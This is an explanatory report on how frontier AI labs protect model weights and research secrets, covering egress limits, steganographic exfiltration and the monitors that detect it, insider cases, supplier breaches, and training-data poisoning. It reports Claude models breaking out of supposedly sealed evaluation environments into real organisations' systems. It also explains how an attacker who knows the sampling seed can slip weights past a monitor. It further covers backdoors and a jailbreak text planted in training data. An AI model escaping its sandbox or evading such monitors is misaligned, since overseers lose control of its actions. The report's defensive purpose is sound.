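Even when it works, attestation proves only which program is running. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory, the attacker can steal the weights despite the hardware's protection. Programs that run large models are complicated and change often, so a lab may unknowingly approve one with such a flaw.

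An attacker may also be able to infer secrets from the hardware by observing how long an operation takes, which parts of memory the program uses or how much power the chip draws. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors in these ways, and by attaching equipment to machines they had physical access to. RAND's SL5 measures include adding random noise and delays to hide these signals, which slows the system. A frontier model runs across many chips, so the lab also has to protect the links between them as carefully as the chips.

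A lab also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who obtains a chip's factory key can sign a false statement that an approved program is running on a machine they control, and the key management system will then send them the key to the weights. A program that serves the public also has to send answers out of the protected area, and an attacker who has corrupted that program can hide data in those answers.

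### The arithmetic of an egress limit

A thief inside the network still has to get a terabyte of weights out, and an egress limit slows this down. At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a data centre connection, the transfer takes about 13 minutes and would probably finish before anyone had looked into the first alert. At one megabyte a second it takes 11.6 days, and at 40 kilobytes a second it takes 289 days.

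At four bytes per token, the slowest of these rates carries about 10,000 tokens a second, enough to serve 200 users at once if each gets 50 tokens a second. This may be enough for a research team that doesn't need to move large files, but a popular product needs far more. The lab also has to enforce the limit on separate equipment, because an intruder who controls a server can switch off a limit that runs on it. RAND moves this control into hardware at SL4 for this reason.

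Anthropic disclosed egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards in its safety policy. It called the limits "preliminary" and did not disclose the rate. It expected to lower them eventually to the point where even a thief who had broken into much of its network would have great difficulty taking the weights before being noticed. The work had already led the company to examine how data was leaving its systems, and it also helped prepare for possibly moving the weights to isolated networks.

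Of the more than 100 controls in the programme, Anthropic singled out the egress limits as the most specific to protecting weights. Many of the others, such as two-party authorization, followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations. The programme was not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company, or insiders who could get access to the systems that process weights.

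### Smaller files and more exits

The 289-day figure applies only if the thief takes the file without compressing it. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work at full speed straight away. A thief can compress the model further, because he can accept a damaged copy and repair it later.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far a model's weights could be compressed. They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short shared list. They then did the same to the remaining errors, up to four times. To repair the model, they retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training.

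Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model, to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining to repair the damage, the model had lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test. A model that started from random weights and got the same retraining did no better than chance, so the retraining had not simply taught the model everything again. They describe the compression as sixteenfold compared with 16-bit weights, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The trillion-weight model, which already uses eight bits per weight, would shrink about sevenfold.

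They also suggest a simple way to estimate the chance that a theft succeeds. If the lab has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, the chance that a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The table applies this formula to the trillion-weight model, using an invented 1% daily chance of detection.

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 40 kilobytes a second | Chance of going unnoticed at 40 kilobytes a second |
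| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 289 days | 5% |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 145 days | 23% |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 40 hours | 42 days | 66% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 3.5 hours | 3.6 days | 96% |

The bottom row is speculative. It comes from Llama-3-70B, whose weights stayed close to their original values when Brown and colleagues compressed them to 0.1 bits each. They suggest that such a model could be recovered, but having weights close to the originals does not guarantee that a model works. Even the 1.15-bit result comes from a model several hundred times smaller than the one in the table. A larger version, Qwen2-7B, scored only 48.5% on the multiple-choice test at 1.52 bits per weight, though it had a twentieth as much retraining. However, measurements by Brown and colleagues suggest that bigger models may be easier to compress.

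RAND had already advised labs to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. Four-bit versions often work well, and if a model consists of many specialised sections, a thief might need only some of them. On that assumption, a lab that wants a theft to take 289 days must set the limit at four kilobytes, or about 1,000 tokens, per second.

Brown and colleagues also tried making weights harder to compress, and changing them over time so that they are harder for a thief to collect. They preferred a third defence, a hidden mark in the weights that helps the owner identify a stolen copy. The mark needs few resources and is fairly robust, but it helps only after the theft.

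Many exits weaken the limit even more than compression does. Suppose a lab has 10,000 servers with the weights and limits each one to sending 40 kilobytes a second. An attacker who controls all of them can take a different ten-thousandth of the file from each and get the whole terabyte out in 42 minutes. The lab therefore has to add up the traffic from every exit, including those in other companies' data centres.

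### Looking for weights in the answers

A limit on total outgoing data can't be very low for a busy public service, even if it is enforced perfectly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a service that sends out roughly a terabyte of answers a day, which is 11.6 megabytes, or nearly three million tokens, per second. The limit has to let all of this through, so an attacker who could fill every answer with weights would copy out the whole model in a day.

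Customers would notice if their answers turned into numbers, so the attacker has to hide the data in normal text, which is called steganography. A model often assigns almost equal probabilities to two possible next words. An attacker who controls the server can pick one to send a 0 or the other to send a 1, and the answer still reads normally. An accomplice with an ordinary account collects the answers and decodes them.

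Rinberg and colleagues look for this by rerunning some of the answers. A model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates, but the random draw depends on a starting number called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, a second computer should pick the same token. The lab records every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server checks a random sample. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

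The results never match perfectly, because chips round their calculations slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change the outcome when two options are nearly tied. An attacker can hide information in these differences, so the researchers calculated how much would fit. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. If the attacker first shrank the file to 144 gigabytes, it might take only 29 days.

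The scheme works only if the attacker cannot control the checking server, alter the records or predict which answers the lab will check. The attacker must also have no other way to get the weights out, such as by encoding them in the timing of the answers. The scheme has little effect on the lab's researchers, but the lab has to keep customers' conversations at least until it has checked them, which may conflict with its privacy promises.

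Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote the earlier paper and a follow-up. This doesn't establish that Anthropic uses the method, but it does show where the company's interest in egress limits has led. The follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), turned the earlier method into an alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. This alarm went off falsely in nearly every series of 250 honest answers.

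Rinberg and colleagues give their false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even at the lower rate, there would be about five false alarms in 50,000 tokens, and 250 answers can easily contain that many tokens. The alarm also completely missed an attacker who didn't know the seed, because it was triggered only by tokens that were both wrong for the seed and ranked low by the model, while this attacker always chose tokens ranked near the top. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier paper, which had left each lab to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

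Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine it with a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 + λ(*A* − *q*). *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ, chosen beforehand, sets how strongly the answer can move the score. Honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average, so the chance that it ever brings the score to 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for a mistake in estimating *q* doubles this limit to 1%. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with its own threshold for how clear a mismatch has to be.

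In tests on four models, the monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only in very close choices, where honest mismatches are common. The monitor always caught this attacker on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but never on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030, because honest runs of that model disagree more often. The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the traffic and software stay as they were when the lab measured *q*, so a lab that changes its software every week would have to keep measuring it.

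The leak that the monitor missed is slow. At 0.030 bits per token, an attacker who controlled every server in a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day could steal about a gigabyte a day. Stealing the full file would take nearly three years, and a 144-gigabyte version about five months. The monitor might catch the attacker in that time, since the tests stopped after 250 answers. But the attacker could steal a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers. A lab can limit the damage by giving each server a key that opens only that server's copy of the weights.

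## Employees and other insiders

An employee who wants to steal from a lab may not need to defeat any of its technical defences, because the lab has already given her a laptop, a badge and permission to read some of its secrets. Insiders misuse such access for different reasons, and some mean no harm.

| Insider | What happens | Controls that help most | What the controls miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
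| Spy | Takes the job in order to steal, or agrees to steal later | Vetting, need-to-know access, monitoring, searches for hidden devices | Someone patient who takes only what her job lets her see |
| Employee leaving for a rival | Copies files before going, or simply remembers | Device control, exit procedures | Anything in her head |
| Coerced employee | Gives in to blackmail or a threat to her family | A second person's approval, a safe way to report the threat | Someone too frightened to report it |
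| Careless employee | Talks too freely or puts a file in the wrong place | Compartments, training, device control | Conversations outside the office |

A security team that notices an odd download usually can't tell which of these it is looking at, and the courts have had trouble telling them apart too.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to prosecutors, he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He uploaded more than 1,000 files, according to the 2025 indictment. The files described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom networking card.

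Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding also joined investor meetings for one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either. A Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding promoted the company in China, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as if Ding was at work.

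In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the economic espionage convictions because the evidence was too weak to show that Ding knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, as the crime requires. The trade secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

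Ding still stands convicted of stealing from Google, but not of doing it for China. Google lost the same files whatever his motive, and the same controls might have stopped him.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and U.S. permanent resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On September 30, 2026, the company's security team found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), OpenAI said it used AI to trace the device to an employee, whom it fired and reported to the FBI.

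Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. An indictment followed on October 27. It does not charge him with espionage or trade secret theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. He has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to begin on January 20, so everything that follows is an allegation.

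In a November filing, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer. Dozens were recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and some had AI-generated transcripts. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* adds that he appeared to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential partnership document. The Justice Department says the device was installed around September 28, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. If both accounts are right, OpenAI found this device within two days but missed several weeks of recording.

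Prosecutors also said he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI AI tool, about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that he was in contact with Saudi officials in the same weeks. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

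In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, but a week later one told the court that investigators had certainly found trade secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond. Tse said the case did not, at that point, involve a "spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors then asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that they would argue the motion on December 3.

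OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. However, an egress limit on the weights does not prevent someone from using a microphone to record executives discussing the next product.

### xAI and the engineer who left

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain secrets about Grok, xAI's chatbot. The suit named Xuechen Li, an engineer already involved in a separate case with xAI, according to IANS's *Musk's xAI alleges theft of trade secrets in lawsuit against OpenAI*.

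Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's first trade secret complaint against OpenAI because it alleged misconduct by eight former xAI employees but none by OpenAI (Cumhuriyet, *xAI'nin OpenAI'ye açtığı ticari sır davası reddedildi*). On June 15, 2026, she dismissed the amended complaint without leave to amend, finding that xAI still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). She also objected that xAI had treated questions about a recruit's past experience as an attempt to get trade secrets, according to Asan (2026), *ABD'de, xAI'ın "ticari sırlarını çaldığı" iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü*.

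The ruling did not settle xAI's separate dispute with Li, or whether he took anything. But it suggests that a lab can't expect much from suing the company its engineers move to, because the lab would have to show what that company knew, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

### Vetting and nationality

A lab can confirm a candidate's identity, degrees and past jobs, and talk to former colleagues. For a sensitive post, it might also ask about debts, outside businesses and contacts with foreign governments, any of which could give leverage to someone trying to recruit the candidate as a spy. These checks work best against a spy with an invented past. They probably wouldn't have stopped Ding, who had a real career in Silicon Valley and had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload.

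A lab therefore has to keep vetting employees after it hires them. A rule that employees must disclose outside work helps because it gives the security team something definite to check. An employee who secretly runs another AI company breaks the rule even if no one can prove theft.

Some people would go further and keep citizens of rival countries away from sensitive work, or out of the company. This treats many honest people as suspects because of something they can't change. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," Alfozan's lawyer William Pernik wrote in an email quoted in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). Pernik was defending a client, but his statement is hard to fault as a principle of justice.

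The law also limits how a lab can choose its employees. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had favoured temporary visa holders over US workers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026). A ban on hiring foreigners would discriminate in the opposite direction, but a company needs legal advice before it sorts applicants by immigration status for any reason.

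Such a ban would also screen people poorly. A rule that reserved sensitive work for citizens and permanent residents would have excluded Ding when Google hired him in 2019. But he became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before the uploads began, so the rule would not have prevented them. Alfozan is a permanent resident too. A foreign intelligence service can also recruit an American who needs money. And the lab would lose researchers it can't easily replace.

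Ties abroad carry a risk because a government can threaten an engineer's parents if they live within its reach. The engineer is the person most likely to know about the threat, but she has less reason to report it to an employer that already suspects her. A lab can ask all its staff the same questions about outside pressure and promise that nobody will lose their job for reporting it. The lab might still have to move the engineer off a sensitive project for a while, which will feel like a punishment even if the security team explains it kindly.

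### Need-to-know access and compartments

Under a need-to-know rule, employees can see a secret only if their work requires it. Each set of sensitive material has an owner, who decides who gets access and removes people when they no longer need it. A compartment applies this rule to everything about a project, including its code, documents, chat channels and meetings. For instance, an engineer who makes finished models cheaper to run might never see the recipe for the next training run, so she could not reveal it if someone bribed or threatened her.

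Compartments also limit what careless employees can reveal, because people can't disclose methods they don't know about. Other controls do little to prevent such leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations, conference presentations and social occasions among the major risks to research secrets, and say technical controls alone can't deal with them.

The usual objection to compartmentalizing research is that it is a bad way to do science. Two teams in a compartmented lab may each spend a month on the same failed experiment. Machine learning grew out of universities, where people discuss their work openly. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness because it attracts employees and can lead to breakthroughs. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity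 for security".

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because fewer people can see, for example, how a team tested a model. The OpenAI employees who warned that nobody was properly monitoring new models could do so only because they knew about the testing. A lab could let a few safety reviewers read the material in every compartment, but those reviewers would then be among the people a spy would most want to recruit.

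A sensible compromise is to restrict a few things, such as the details of the next big training run, to the people who need them, and leave most research open within the company. Even that takes persistent work, because researchers request access as soon as they need it, but nobody hurries to remove it after they stop needing it.

### Why headcount matters

If each person with access to a secret independently has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming compromised, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised within a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. This is 4.9% for 50 people, 63% for 1,000, and 99.5% for 5,300, about the size of Anthropic's staff in September 2026.

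The 0.1% is illustrative, since nobody has a reliable figure. A compromised employee may also fail to steal anything, especially where two-party authorization applies. If a theft needs two compromised employees, the chance of having at least two is about 0.12% among 50 people and 26% among 1,000.

That last result depends heavily on the assumption that insiders become compromised independently, and they don't always. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced the indictment of three engineers for conspiring to steal from Google and other companies and moving data to places including Iran. These are allegations, but friends and relatives can recruit each other. If compromised people tend to come in groups, the 63% is probably too high, because the same number of people would be involved in fewer separate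 incidents, and the 0.12% could be far too low.

The calculation also assumes that a smaller group doesn't attract more attention per person. If a spy service that would have spread its effort over 1,000 people now concentrates on 50, the risk for each could rise twentyfold to 2%. The chance that at least one gives in would then be 64%, and the lab would have gained nothing. In practice the lab should still gain something, because the service has to find out who the 50 are and the lab can check on 50 people much more carefully than on 1,000.

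Staff turnover matters more for research secrets than for weights. If 50 employees know a secret and the lab replaces the ten who leave each year, after five years 100 people will know it (assuming it isn't outdated by then), and half of them will work elsewhere. Contractors with the same access add to the total.

### Devices, monitoring and departures

A lab that manages its employees' laptops can block USB storage and uploads to personal cloud accounts. This control is the most directly relevant to what Ding did, though it may have been harder to apply at Google than elsewhere because his personal account was on Google's own cloud service. No laptop setting can stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone. To prevent that in its most sensitive rooms, a lab has to ask people to leave their phones outside and then search the rooms for any devices they brought in.

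Monitoring software records what each account opens, copies and sends, and flags unusual behaviour. Monitoring is more useful when someone compares different kinds of record. If Ding's badge opened a door in California while his laptop was connecting from China, either record alone would look ordinary. The need for such comparisons is one reason to run an insider-risk programme, in which security, personnel and legal staff work together. They can then connect a resignation reported to the personnel department with a download the security team saw the week before.

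Most alerts will still be wrong. Suppose five of a lab's 5,300 employees are stealing, and the software flags all five along with 1% of the honest staff. Then 53 of the 58 people flagged are innocent. An alert justifies looking at more records but is not enough to accuse anyone.

Monitoring can also frighten innocent employees, including those trying to report wrongdoing. The software may be unable to distinguish a thief from an employee who gathers documents about a safety problem and sends them to a regulator. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at large AI companies, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk*, but employees have to believe that the protection will work. The same article reports that OpenAI, as part of its litigation with Musk, subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, who campaigned for the bill, for his private messages about it.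 Calvin called this intimidation.

A lab can reduce the risk that monitoring will be used against whistleblowers by limiting who may read the records and for what purpose. Executives shouldn't be able to search them to find out who complained about a release. Employees also need a way to reach the board or a regulator without going through the managers they are complaining about. A thief can still claim to be a whistleblower, but the files taken can help distinguish the two, since someone reporting a skipped safety test rarely needs a thousand files about chip design.

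When an employee resigns, the lab should cancel her accounts and keys, collect her devices, and review what she has copied. It may want to end her access to sensitive projects on the day she gives notice. The review has to go back a long way. Prosecutors dated the main run of Ding's uploads from May 2022 to May 2023, and he was still at Google in December 2023, so a check of only his final month would have missed them. The lab can use an exit interview to remind her what she has promised to keep confidential, but she will still remember how the last model was trained. California largely bans agreements that would stop her from joining a competitor, so the lab mostly has to rely on her honesty and on its secrets going out of date.

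The hiring lab should also tell new recruits in writing not to bring anything from their old employer, and its interviewers should know which questions not to ask.

### AI agents with company accounts

In April 2025 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's CISO, predicted that companies might have AI "virtual employees" within a year, with their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords. He warned that many of the security problems were still unsolved, including how to secure the accounts and what to do if an agent went rogue (Nolan, 2025, *AI employees with ‘memories’ and company passwords are a year away*).

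The easiest way to give an AI agent access is to let it use an employee's login. The agent can then do anything the employee can, including things unrelated to its task, and the records won't show which of them took an action. Giving the agent its own account fixes the records, but if that account can read every project, so can anyone allowed to ask the agent a question.

A safer arrangement gives the agent its own account and allows each request, such as opening a file, only if it is within the permissions of both the current task and the person asking. The agent's credentials expire when the task ends, it can't grant itself more access, and a person approves anything hard to undo. The agent's memory needs the same limits, or the agent may repeat one project's secrets while working on another.

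These checks might not have stopped the Codex searches that prosecutors describe, because Alfozan may have had permission to read everything the tool found. An assistant can search years of messages in minutes, so a lab should review what employees are allowed to read before giving them one. The lab can also monitor what employees ask it, though that again raises the concern about whistleblowers.

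The headcount calculation works poorly for AI agents because they may all be copies of one model, whereas employees differ in their circumstances and weaknesses. Hidden instructions in a document that mislead one agent could mislead the rest, so adding agents might barely change the chance of an incident while greatly increasing the damage from one.

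## Suppliers, data centres and the training pipeline

A frontier lab also depends on outside suppliers. It may run its models in another company's data centre, on chips that a third company designed, using software that volunteers wrote. Any of these suppliers could leak or alter something, and the lab usually can't vet their staff or monitor their computers.

| Supplier | What it could leak | What it could alter | What the lab can require |
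| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud host | Weights in memory, encryption keys, customer traffic | The software beneath the lab's own programs | Machines that serve nobody else, keys that only the lab holds, confidential computing |
| Chip maker | The factory keys that vouch for a chip | Chip designs and built-in software | Signed updates, independent testing, security features ordered in advance |
| Data-centre operator | Disks, data passing through cables | Servers, cables, power and cooling | Guards, escorts, a record of every visit |
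| Open-source project | Passwords and keys on any machine that installs its code | Any program that uses its code | Almost nothing, so the lab has to check the code itself |
| Data contractor | What the lab is teaching its models | Training examples and ratings | Separate accounts for each project, records of who wrote what |
| Outside evaluator | Access to unreleased models | Test results | Sealed test environments, live monitoring |
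| Early-access customer | Its access to the model, or a copy if it has one | Little | Named users, limits on use, marked copies |

The lab can put most of these requirements in a contract, along with a right to inspect and a duty to report break-ins quickly. A small data contractor will accept almost any terms, but a chip maker with a queue of customers may not. A lab may also rent computing from a competitor, as Anthropic does from Google. A contract can't undo a leak, so the lab should limit what each supplier holds.

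### Copies in other people's hands

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave copies to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, and that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

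In both cases the weights leaked without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. A developer that gives copies to 50 recipients relies on the least careful of them. It can avoid this by keeping the weights and letting outsiders send requests, but some customers, such as banks, may want the model on their own machines so that their data never leaves. The developer can then give each customer a slightly different copy, so that a leak can be traced to its source. Mensch said the Mistral file carried a watermark, but this evidently didn't deter the person who leaked it.

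### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A dozen launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other organisations could use it for defence. A small group in a private Discord channel got access on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

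One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group then guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of that knowledge came from data hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

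The Mercor breach started with another supplier's program, LiteLLM, which is free and lets software use many companies' models through one interface. A group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, and Lapsus$ then used the compromised program to get into Mercor and allegedly take about four terabytes of data, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the stolen data might include the labs' training methods. A data contractor has to know what a lab wants its models to learn, so it holds some of the lab's research secrets.

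The Discord group sent requests to Mythos Preview and got answers, as an ordinary customer does, and nobody has reported that it copied the model's weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. Anthropic could cut off the group's access after discovering it, whereas Meta and Mistral couldn't recall their leaked files.

The system serving a model should check whether each user is allowed to use that model, so that security doesn't depend on keeping its web address secret. Monitoring for dangerous requests wouldn't have helped much here, because the group reportedly stuck to simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attention.

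David Lindner, the CISO of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". If each of 3,000 users had a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the illustrative rate used earlier for employees, the chance of at least one being compromised that year would be 95%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. The Discord group's success makes that more plausible, but there is no public evidence of it.

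### Outside evaluators

Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute often test a model with its safeguards against cyberattacks reduced, to see what it can do. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, argues that labs should protect their riskier internal versions, including those without safeguards, more strongly than their best public model. It says the protection should at least be enough to stop an OC4 attacker, usually a state.

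The known incidents with evaluators in 2026 were failures to contain a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems, all during evaluations built by one partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection had been left open by mistake.

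Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. Anthropic now asks partners who run such tests to use a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API, to keep the API keys outside that environment, and to check its configuration before every evaluation. Partners also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, and run a monitor that ends any test in which the model goes out of bounds. These precautions are sensible, but an evaluator that follows a lab's rules too closely may become less independent of the lab.

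### Software from strangers

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download packages of ready-made code from public repositories, and each package may bring in others. An attacker who alters one popular package can reach thousands of companies at once.

The best-documented case at a frontier lab involved TanStack, a set of free packages for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that the attackers took over the machine that built TanStack's releases while it was running, so they could publish the malicious versions through the project's own release system without stealing a password to the public package library.

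OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from the code repositories those employees could open. It reports no evidence that the attackers compromised OpenAI's production systems or intellectual property, which would include the model weights, though the statement doesn't mention them. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, which a thief might have used to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by June 12.

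After an earlier attack of this kind, OpenAI had begun setting its computers to refuse newly released packages, which gives other people time to spot malicious code in them. The two affected devices had not yet received the new settings.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. The malicious version stayed on the main public library of Python code for an hour and 44 minutes, so waiting even one day to install new versions would probably have kept it out. Such delays also hold up urgent security fixes, so a lab needs a quick way to make exceptions. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach.

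The cause was a mistake made months before, in May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but never cancelled the key, which the attacker later used to take over the project's code. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how the attacker used three engineers' accounts, one to change the release process, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records. The approval rule failed because the attacker controlled both of the first two accounts. It would have been stronger if the second engineer had needed to touch a physical security key.

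A lab can also limit what malicious code can do once inside. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a program that steals a password there has trouble sending it anywhere. Blocking traffic is much harder on laptops, which need the internet for ordinary work, and the TanStack malware got into OpenAI through employees' devices.

### Tampering with a model

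An attacker who gets into the training pipeline may prefer to change what the model learns rather than steal the weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A crude form of subversion is a political slant, which ordinary testing should reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For instance, a coding model might write sound programs for most customers but leave exploitable flaws when its input contains signs that the customer is a government contractor.

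Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because a sabotaged model does worse on tests. But Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, warned in her talk *Security* (2025) that covert sabotage could be very hard to detect and might gradually waste a lab's resources. Her worry seems justified for a lab's largest training run yet, because the lab has no earlier run of that size to compare it with. If the result is slightly disappointing, the researchers will probably suspect their own methods first.

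Some attackers can tamper with a model without entering the lab, by planting poisoned documents on the public websites where it collects training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that an attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents for each, even though the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. Banerjee and Aarne give the number as 250. People had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the text, which is impractical when there are trillions of tokens. Frontier models are much larger than those tested, so the result may not carry over to them.

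In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne report that the text let users get around the model's refusals. A lab can filter its training data for such text, but an intruder who has studied the filter can write text that passes it.

### Why a tampered model is hard to recognise

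A lab can check whether a file has changed by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. This works well for finished files, but a hash reveals much less about what went into them.

| Where the attacker acts | What comparing hashes reveals |
| --- | --- |
| A public web page, before the lab collects it | Nothing, because the lab's own copy is poisoned |
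| A contractor's training examples | Only changes made after the contractor recorded the hash |
| Training code | Any difference from the version that reviewers approved |
| A saved checkpoint | Any change since the lab saved it |
| The finished weights | Any change since training ended |

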